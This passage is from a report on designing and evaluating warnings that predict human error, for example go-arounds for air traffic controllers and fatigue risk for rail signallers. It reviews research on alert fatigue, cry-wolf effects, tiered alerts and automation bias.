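SafeOPS, a European project from 2021 to 2022, shows what people want from a warning when they have very little time. It forecast go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing, climb away and try again. A go-around is a normal safety manoeuvre, not an operational error, but it can surprise a tower controller who has just cleared another aircraft to take off, and at some airports the two aircraft's routes conflict. The pilots are busy flying, so the controller may not hear from them until tens of seconds after the go-around starts.

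*Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) reports on 11 workshops and interviews with nine controllers. The prediction tool wasn't ready for live use, so the controllers watched animations of real traffic in which an aircraft's symbol changed colour when the tool predicted a go-around. They then explained what they would do.

An early version of the model gave few warnings, and most were correct. About 35 of every 10,000 approaches to one airport end in a go-around. The model would catch 15 of them, miss 20 and give two false warnings. At a second airport it would catch only seven or eight, with one false warning.

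All nine controllers said that an unpredicted go-around would leave them no worse off than today, when every go-around comes as a surprise. They were more concerned about false warnings. Seven said their use of the tool would depend on its reliability, and that they would want to switch off an inaccurate one. *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, summarises the finding that controllers accepted unpredicted go-arounds as long as the predicted ones carried 90% confidence.

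That figure came partly from six of the nine controllers, who preferred a simple warning above a threshold, typically 90% or higher, to a changing percentage. If the forecasts are well calibrated, at least 90% of the warnings will be correct with a threshold of 90% or higher.

The controllers' planned responses help explain why they set such a high threshold for warnings. They said they would often hold a departure even if the chance of a go-around was 50% or less, because safety comes before capacity. A tool that displayed every moderate risk would therefore delay many aircraft unnecessarily.

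### What the controllers did with a prediction

Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, tested these responses with five controllers on a simple simulator. They chose a difficult case at Munich airport, with poor visibility and a departure squeezed between two landings on the same runway. They scripted the predictions, and each one appeared when the arriving aircraft was two, four or six nautical miles from the runway. In the go-around scenarios, the pilots were due to abandon the landing at 0.9 miles.

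The table combines the simulator results with the accuracy of a later model built from 227,044 approaches to Munich. The warning times are based on the simulator's approach speed of 135 knots.

| Distance from runway | Warning time | Go-arounds caught | Warnings correct | Closest distance between aircraft | Controller actions after go-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | None | None | None | 3,579 m | 3 |
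| 2 miles | 29 seconds | 34% | 88% | 3,837 m | 3 |
| 4 miles | 83 seconds | 21% | 87% | 4,514 m | 1 |
| 6 miles | 136 seconds | 8% | 91% | 5,482 m | 1 |

Without a warning, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other horizontally, less than the required three miles, with too little vertical separation to make up for it. A warning at two miles made no real difference, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. With a warning at four or six miles, the controller could hold that aircraft on the ground, and the two kept the required separation throughout.

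False warnings reduce runway capacity but not the separation between aircraft. After a false warning at six miles, the departing aircraft missed its slot and the arriving aircraft landed normally. When the false warning came at four miles, the departing aircraft was already on the runway. The controller held it there, blocking the runway, and had to order a go-around for the arriving aircraft, which would otherwise have landed.

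In that last result, the response to a false warning caused the predicted event, so a simple log would count the warning as correct. This is the reverse of the problem in Section 1, where a successful protective action can make a correct warning look false. Measuring accuracy therefore requires a record of who started the go-around and why.

The simulation can't show how often the tool would prevent a loss of separation, because it covered one traffic situation, used fixed aircraft settings and assumed that controllers were willing to use the predictions. *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) calls for a cost-benefit study to determine how many warnings must be correct. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) uses automated simulations to examine the new procedures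 more widely, because only a few runs with controllers had been possible.

Forecasts of operational errors hours ahead are unlikely to meet a 90% standard. In section 4's example, 2.9% of warnings were correct at the better threshold. Such warnings can still be useful to a supervisor who has hours to arrange an easy precaution, but they should not be shown to a controller who has 83 seconds to respond.

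### What a usable warning contains

The supervisor in section 1 needs more than a red band. A usable warning would identify the person or place, the period, the likelihood and the reasons, then suggest an action and a deadline. This example uses invented figures:

| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or where | Signaller at position 3 |
| When | 03:00 to 05:00 |
| How likely | About 1 in 100 for an error in each hour, ten times the usual risk |
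| Why | Four hours' sleep, and a track handover at 03:30 |
| What to do | Move the handover to 01:00, or arrange relief from 03:00 |
| Decide by | 00:15 to move the handover, 01:15 to arrange relief |

The deadline for choosing an action is the time it must take effect minus the time needed to arrange it. If the maintenance crew needs 45 minutes' notice to start at 01:00, the supervisor has to decide by 00:15. If a replacement must take over at 03:00 and needs 90 minutes to travel and 15 minutes for a briefing, the deadline is 01:15. A warning that gives only the start of the risky period would not show that both options expire well before 03:00.

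How much a warning should display depends on how busy the recipient is. In Humm and Abate's interviews, only two of the nine controllers said they understood what the percentage meant, and four worried that someone might misread a number beside the aircraft's callsign as part of it. One liked the idea of watching the probability rise or fall. Humm and Abate recommended replacing the number with a colour and the letters "GA", and showing nothing for less likely go-arounds.

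A supervisor planning the night has more time and can compare "1 in 100" with the usual risk. But extra detail can still confuse people, as it did the nurses and planners in section 1's rostering study, who often misread the ranges around a forecast. A single frequency shown beside the usual risk is probably the best starting point, and a site can test it by asking supervisors to explain what it means.

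The controllers disagreed about whether the display should show the cause of a predicted go-around. Two thought it was the one important thing missing, while four said reading it would take too long. Seven wanted details such as weather only on request. SafeOPS's *Integrated Risk Framework* adds that controllers want to know the causes so they can learn how the tool works, even if they are too busy to check them during heavy traffic. Training sessions and reviews after the shift could cover these causes.

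SafeTeam tested explanations with six air traffic supervisors, who had to divide a simplified airspace between two controllers. In each trial, a supervisor first chose from three possible splits using only the number of aircraft. They then saw a complexity score for each new sector and chose again. In half the trials, they also saw the factors behind the score, including the number of potential conflicts and how traffic would change during the hour.

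The supervisors changed some of their choices after seeing the score, about equally often with and without the explanation. With the explanation, they picked the best split more often and trusted the score more, but were no more confident in their own decisions. However, the researchers had partly defined the best split by the complexity score, so some of the improvement may only mean that supervisors agreed with the tool more often.

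The supervisors also did worse when the trend within the hour favoured a different split from the overall score. They seem to have followed the score even though they could see the trend. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that designers should build an important trend into the score rather than leave the recipient to combine the two.

### Recommending an action: the chemical-plant experiments

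A warning can also tell people exactly what to do. Researchers in Italy and Ireland tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Participants responded to faults that had already begun, so the experiments tested help with the response rather than forecasts of human error.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group saw every alarm and used paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system that recommended actions. Each group had one more feature than the last, so comparing consecutive groups can show what each feature adds.

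Everyone faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third and hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down until a colleague in the plant could fix the fault.

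The researchers recorded how quickly and accurately people responded, and ranked the consequences from a safe recovery to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor. They also graded overall performance by recovery time, rating the fastest quarter "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". Half of the participants would be rated "poor" however well they did, so the consequences are a better guide to safety.

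*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people, some with an AI system and some without. The system detected when the plant was drifting from normal and recommended specific settings. People who had it performed significantly better and reported a lower workload.

The effect on awareness is less clear. The researchers report greater awareness of the situation in the paper's abstract, but warn in its introduction that the system could reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance. They measured awareness through participants' ratings of their own awareness and through questions during the task. Both the report and the warning could be true, because someone who follows good instructions may feel well informed while losing track of the plant.

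Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues that measured errors directly. In it, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. With a support system, they made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster. Experienced operators might gain less because they already know many of the procedures.

### A response procedure

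A control centre could adapt the following page for its supervisors.

1. **Acknowledge.** Accept the warning within 10 minutes. If you don't, the system sends it to your deputy. Accepting it means that you are now responsible for the decision, not that you agree with the forecast.

2. **Check against local knowledge.** Ask the worker how they slept and how they feel. Make sure that the roster and work plan behind the forecast are still correct. Look for anything the model lacks, such as a trainee on the next position, a faulty radio or a change in the weather.

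3. **Choose.** Rule out any action whose deadline has passed. From the rest, pick one that addresses the reason for the warning: relief or a nap for fatigue, a split or less traffic for overload, a new time for a delicate task. Check that it doesn't leave another position short. You may decide to do nothing. If you think the work is unsafe and you can't reduce the risk, call the duty manager, who can stop the job.

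4. **Record the reason.** Write down your decision, the time and one sentence explaining it. Include actions that you wanted to take but couldn't. "No qualified relief available" is more useful than "warning declined".

5. **Review.** At the end of the shift, record whether the action took place and whether an error or near miss followed. Each month, managers read these records with some of the workers and supervisors involved. If the same obstacle keeps appearing, they fix it or change the warning. For example, if supervisors repeatedly can't find relief at 03:00, the planner adds a standby signaller to the night roster.

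## Why people stop responding to warnings

The response procedure in section 5 helps only while supervisors keep using it. People who receive many warnings that seem false or useless often respond to fewer of them, a decline researchers call *alert fatigue*. The term covers several mechanisms, and each should leave a different pattern in a site's records.

| Mechanism | What happens | Pattern in the records |
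|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People notice a repeated signal less, even if it is accurate | Response to a new warning starts high and falls with exposure |
| Loss of trust | False warnings convince people that the next one will be false too (the "cry-wolf" effect) | Response falls after false warnings and recovers after correct ones |
| Probability matching | People respond to roughly the share of warnings they expect to be correct | Each person's response rate settles near the positive predictive value |
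| Lack of time | People would respond but have more urgent work | The same person ignores more warnings in busy hours than in quiet ones |

A falling response rate could come from any of the first three causes, or from the workplace getting busier. To tell these apart, a site has to record how busy each recipient was and what happened after their earlier warnings.

### Looking for habituation in hospital records

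*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for these patterns among 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. They received nearly 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years, mostly reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations.

The number of reminders mattered more than habituation in the study. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. Habituation would have made acceptance of new reminders fall after their launch, but acceptance of the six in the study did not decline.

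Some of the link between repeated reminders and ignored ones may arise because an ignored reminder can come back at the next visit. The study is also a weak test of time pressure. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted about as many alerts as the rest, but an annual total doesn't show who was rushed when an alert appeared.

People sometimes respond less to alerts as they get used to them. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that prescribers accepted between 60% and 66% of alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. These alerts were for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

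Doctors accepted only 40% of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers, while the counts imply that they accepted 96% for everyone else. The difference looks more like judgement than fatigue, since a doctor may reasonably continue a drug that a patient has already tolerated.

### What changes when people can check

The evidence for probability matching comes mostly from laboratories. For *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of correct alarms. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

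*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports more mixed results from four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers, and the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. Among the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Those who responded to some usually responded to a larger share of alarms than were correct. For example, when half the alarms were correct, they responded to 66%.

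In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check each alarm against perfect data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Because of this checking, participants whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about a fifth less of their other work than their counterparts in the first experiment.

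Raising the time for a check to 14 seconds made little difference, but when participants were given a third task, they ignored most alarms if only 10% were correct. A site that gives supervisors a way to check its warnings therefore also has to give them time to use it.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. *Compliance* means acting on a warning, such as arranging relief for a position with a red band. *Reliance* means not checking when there is no warning, such as leaving the other three positions alone. The same person can do too little of one and too much of the other.

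In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group of eight had no alarm, another had a perfect one, a third had one that sounded falsely, and the fourth had one that missed failures. Each student completed 80 trials, half with a failure.

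| | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Failures without an alarm | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Time to respond after a correct alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Agreement with the alarm when it was rightly silent | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded, but they didn't trust its silence.

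Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked less accurately while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose alarm missed some failures and no more than 131 for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. With so few students, the difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the whole system, or that people keep glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alarm.

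Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their participants relied on silence no matter how many false alarms they had received. One difference is that Manzey's team gave participants the exact rates of false alarms and misses, while the students in Dixon's experiment knew only which kind of fault to expect. If that explains the results, telling supervisors both rates would help them trust the system where it is reliable. Section 7 covers the danger of trusting silence too much.

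### Control rooms

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft may soon come too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 of these alerts at 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres for long-distance traffic and 44% at facilities nearer airports.

None of the alerts without a response preceded an operational error, which makes the lack of response less alarming. When controllers responded, they had acted before the alert in 67% of cases. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. However, the percentages imply that as few as 267 conflict alerts went without a response, and finding no errors among 267 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 90.

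Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits Manzey's second experiment. Controllers can check an alert at a glance on the radar in front of them.

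False alerts can do harm even when controllers handle them well. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that experts judged almost all the short-term conflict alerts they reviewed to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

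### What hospital override rates measure

Most field data come from hospitals, where software records each time a clinician dismisses, or overrides, an alert. In older studies, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease.

But in 650 of those 742 overrides, the clinician chose a reason indicating that they would instead measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked the quickest option on the list and done nothing. An override rate doesn't distinguish them from the clinicians who followed through.

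Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides to be appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most.

Harm is more common when clinicians override a drug alert they should have followed. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) cites a comparison across five types of drug alert that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. A hospital could therefore cut its override rate without making patients safer, if clinicians merely accepted more of the alerts they had been right to dismiss.

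An intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure. The colleague had her back to the patient, and someone had silenced the alarm. Staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was poorer than it might have been.

Low reported alert fatigue can be a bad sign, because staff who don't rely on alerts may not feel fatigued by them. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey would record no alert fatigue for this worker. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends tracking several measures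 instead of a single override rate, including how many alerts each role receives, whether anyone can act on them, why people override them and what happens to safety afterwards.

### Why forecasts hours ahead are harder to trust

An air traffic controller usually learns within minutes whether a conflict alert was right, but a supervisor warned at 22:00 that a rail signaller will be at risk of error from 03:00 seldom finds out. If the night passes without incident, the warning may have been false, relieving the signaller may have prevented an error, or the signaller may have been tired but made no error by chance.

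The example in Section 4 shows how little a supervisor can learn from their own experience. With the stricter threshold, an error would follow 2.9% of warnings if nobody acted, and 1.7% if the supervisor always arranged relief. Over 20 warnings, a supervisor who ignored them all would have a 55% chance of seeing no error, compared with 70% for one who acted on them all. Most supervisors in either group would see nothing go wrong, and those who ignored the warnings would also have avoided many phone calls to arrange relief.

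The supervisor also cannot check a warning the way the controller can with radar. They can ask how the signaller slept, which checks one input to the forecast, but they cannot confirm at 22:00 that a slip will follow at 03:30. They are therefore more like the participants in Manzey's first experiment, who had no way to check, than the participants who did.

If supervisors stop responding to warnings, loss of trust and lack of time are more likely causes than habituation. With four positions staffed around the clock, the stricter threshold would produce about two warnings a day, far fewer than a nurse hears from a bedside monitor. Changing a warning's colour or sound is therefore unlikely to help much.

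### Fewer warnings and better tiers

The obvious remedy is to cut false warnings, but many studies of this measure only the number of alerts. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) reports that an AI filter for implanted heart monitors reduced the alerts clinicians reviewed by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. Reviewing fewer alerts saves time, but it isn't evidence that clinicians responded better to the alerts that remained.

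In the experiment closest to an hours-ahead forecast, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible overnight freeze. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance or decision quality, and both very low and very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decision quality. A site may therefore gain more from telling supervisors "about 1 in 100, ten times the usual risk" than from slightly improving the model. However, a warning about human error is harder to check than a freeze forecast, because a shift without incident reveals little about whether the warning was right.

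Tiers let a system interrupt people only for the most serious risks. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 flagged prescriptions at a Shanghai hospital that used three levels:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
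| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

We can't conclude from these figures that doctors paid more attention to the higher levels, because the software blocked prescriptions at the mandatory level until the doctor changed them, and the levels may have covered different kinds of mistake. Still, the hospital sent more than 52,000 reminders that required no response, and they stopped only 517 prescriptions. A yellow band that requires no action from a supervisor may achieve about as little, and supervisors learn from it that they can put off responding to coloured bands.

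### Repeats and the shift briefing

An hourly forecast can trigger warnings about the same tired signaller at 22:00, 23:00 and midnight. Ancker and colleagues saw reducing repeated warnings as a promising way to keep people responding, but simply muting the repeats is risky.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospital stays to test a model that updates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Its AUC was 0.86 based on each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 based on hour-by-hour predictions, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after the first one lowered the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Early false alerts were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and muting hid the alerts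 closer to its onset. The hospitals ran the model without showing staff its alerts, so the result doesn't account for the possibility that a doctor might remember the first alert while later ones were muted.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a safer way to suppress alerts that works like a snooze button: the controller silences an alert, and it returns if the situation meets further criteria. For a shift supervisor, the system could stop warning about a risk they have already dealt with, then warn again if the risk rises to a higher tier, the replacement calls in sick or the track handover moves. A site can test different quiet periods on old data before anyone sees a warning. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) tested quiet periods of 0, 12 and 24 hours this way for children's intensive care.

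A single briefing at the start of the shift would avoid most repeats and reach the supervisor while they are already planning the night. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* supports this indirectly. Hospital staff in the study said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so that doctors wouldn't have to keep them in mind. This doesn't show that a briefing improves responses to error-risk forecasts, but one would be easy to try. The system would still need to interrupt the supervisor if anything changed later in the night.

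### Actions and feedback

Some warnings should be removed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic project to find alerts that misfired or didn't fit the way people worked. One alert prompted nurses to consider a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis on the patient's list, whatever the reason for admission, and gave them no way to act from within the alert. Another reached doctors before pharmacists had finished the step it depended on.

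Staff seem to value a prediction more when they can act on it. The review *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025) found this for alerts that came with a specific intervention. The monthly review in section 5 could therefore identify warnings that arrived too late to act on, so that managers can send such warnings earlier, send them to someone else or drop them.

Managers and recipients may disagree about which warnings to keep. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Recipients wanted alerts to change care and improve outcomes. An alert can meet the administrators' standard for years even if recipients dismiss it every time.

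Feedback on outcomes has the strongest support in theory, because people who receive warnings hours ahead naturally get so little of it. In Manzey's experiments, participants practised on 100 cases with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and most then estimated the alarm's hits, misses and false alarms quite accurately. A workplace can't give such immediate feedback about an error that might have happened, but it can pool results across supervisors to show each one how often errors and near misses followed several hundred warnings, split by whether anyone acted. Whether such reports keep supervisors responding is still untested.

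Training can help without any change to the warnings. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that a reminder of good alarm practice shortened intensive care nurses' response times by 15% to 23%, while a comparison group didn't improve. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before their units adopted a manual on managing alarms and 46.9% afterward, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Training addresses how people respond to alarms that need a response, so it would be a poor substitute for removing useless ones.

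The overall evidence is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that single-site studies have shown only that tiered warnings, required reasons for overrides and machine-learning filters are feasible.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

People who ignore warnings are often making a sensible choice, though the term "alarm fatigue" implies that they are failing at something. Suppose that 30% of alarms are correct, nobody can check them, and a missed event does as much harm as a needless response. Someone who ignores every alarm is then right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% of alarms, to match the share that are correct, is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

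In section 4's example, an error costs 500 times as much as an hour of relief, so the centre gains by acting on warnings even though only 2.9% of them are right. A supervisor who responded to warnings only as often as they are right would act on six of the 206 and lose almost all of the benefit.

A supervisor who acts on a warning has to make the calls and defend the overtime, and gets no credit for an error that never happened. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, someone had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. Each night without an emergency would have seemed to justify that decision. The blowout in 2010 killed 11 workers, and the silenced alarm may have added to the toll.

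In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked 207 people how much they would pay in advance for a warning about a possible $20 loss, which they could prevent for $5. If the risk of the loss is 5%, even a warning that never misses is worth nothing once it also goes off in about 16% of safe cases, because the cost of needless protection cancels out the savings. Participants paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. When the risk was low, they didn't reduce their offers enough as false alarms became more common. A manager who makes the same mistake could buy a system with so many false alarms that staff would be right to ignore its warnings.

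Designers should therefore start by removing every warning that fails the break-even rule in section 4. They can then make the remaining warnings easier to act on than to ignore. For example, one call could bring in the standby signaller described in section 5. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding instructions, rather than leaving each decision to the operator, when a missed event would be far worse than a false alarm and nobody can check the warning. For a forecast hours ahead, a rule might require a second person to check the work whenever a band turns red. The supervisor should still be able to decline, because they may know that a rested colleague has already replaced the signaller.

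## What goes wrong when people rely on the system too much

A supervisor who trusts a forecast more than its accuracy justifies can make two kinds of error. An *error of commission* means following a wrong warning, such as relieving a rested signaller and bringing in a colleague who is more tired. An *error of omission* means missing a danger because no warning came. For example, the supervisor may not ask how a signaller is, and so not learn that the signaller was up all day with a sick child.

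Both errors come from *automation bias*, which means letting a system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. *Complacency* usually means monitoring a system too little because it normally works. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate problems, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) treats them as one.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a warning, or the lack of one, without looking at readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. A rule that supervisors must ask every signaller about their sleep would help with the weak form, but it would do little to stop a supervisor who learns that a signaller slept two hours and still leaves them in place because the screen shows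 no warning.

### A unit that stops its own checks

Suppose supervisors at a control centre used to talk to each signaller before the shift and look for signs of fatigue. Over several years, 100 errors would have happened without any action. The checks picked out the right person and shift for 80 of them, and relief prevented 32 of those 80 (40%, as in section 4), so 68 errors still happened.

If a centre installs a forecast that misses 30 of every 100 errors, and supervisors arrange relief after every warning, their own checks matter only for the 30 errors the forecast misses.

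| | Cases identified | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Forecast, checks as good as before | 70 + 24 = 94 | 38 | 62 |
| Forecast, checks find a third of missed cases | 70 + 10 = 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Forecast, no checks | 70 | 28 | 72 |

If c is the share of cases that the old checks found and s is the forecast's sensitivity, the break-even point is:

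Share of missed cases the checks must still find = (c − s) / (1 − s) = (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3

Total errors therefore rise if the checks go from finding four in five of the cases that the forecast misses to finding fewer than one in three. The centre would probably not notice, because four extra errors over several years could easily be chance and the forecast's sensitivity would still be 70%.

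Finding 80% of cases is a lot to expect from a conversation. If the old checks found only 50 of every 100 cases, the centre could drop them, rely on a forecast that finds 70, and still have fewer errors than before, although using both would find 85. This assumes that supervisors act on every warning. If they act on only 60%, they respond to 42 cases, fewer than the 50 the old checks found, and a centre that has dropped those checks is worse off. Alert fatigue and over-reliance can therefore combine, because supervisors may dismiss warnings and also treat the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

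### How large the effect is in experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 quantitative studies from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. Romeo and Conti didn't pool the results, but two of the medical experiments they reviewed show how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms with AI suggestions, and Bond and colleagues asked 30 doctors to read heart traces with automated diagnoses.

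| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Heart traces, cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Heart traces, other doctors | 86.4% | 27.4% |

These drops can overstate the harm, since correct advice may have raised some of the figures in the middle column. They are still very large, even for the most experienced readers.

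The inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission, but errors of omission were about as common in every group. In five experiments with 1,435 people, Matzen and colleagues similarly found that participants had more trouble noticing a target the system had missed than noticing a false alarm. A veteran supervisor might therefore spot an absurd red band at once, because it gives them something specific to check, but be no better than a novice at noticing that one is missing.

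Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In the largest, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments with 2,854 people who decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants followed the algorithm selectively. When teachers had similarly low scores, participants were more inclined to dismiss one with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name. Studies of 124 police officers and 114 people making mental health diagnoses also found that people mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought.

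Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why professionals follow wrong advice they say they distrust. In a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, radiologists rated chest X-ray advice as poorer when it came from an AI system, but relied on it anyway. Both patterns could occur in a control room. A supervisor who already doubts one signaller may accept every red band beside that name but question those beside others.

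### Who is susceptible, and what protects them

Knowing the job well is the most consistent protection, but it is only partial, as the radiologists show. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those trained in wound care accepted false AI advice less often, while those who saw more benefit in AI accepted such advice more often.

Knowing about AI protects people less reliably. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 people on identifying aircraft and found that those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much. People with little knowledge tended to avoid it, and those with the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had trained in AI literacy. A supervisor might therefore gain more from learning to recognise a tired colleague than from a short course on how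 the forecast works, though none of these studies compared the two.

There is only weak evidence that holding people accountable reduces overreliance. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling them that the system could make errors significantly affected how thoroughly they checked its recommendations, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. A study of this size could miss a modest effect.

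Heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias worse. In one experiment, people in a high-risk condition trusted an alerting system more, regardless of how reliable it was. Supervisors are therefore most likely to rely on the forecast on busy, short-staffed nights, when they have the least time to check what it missed.

### Do people and systems do better together?

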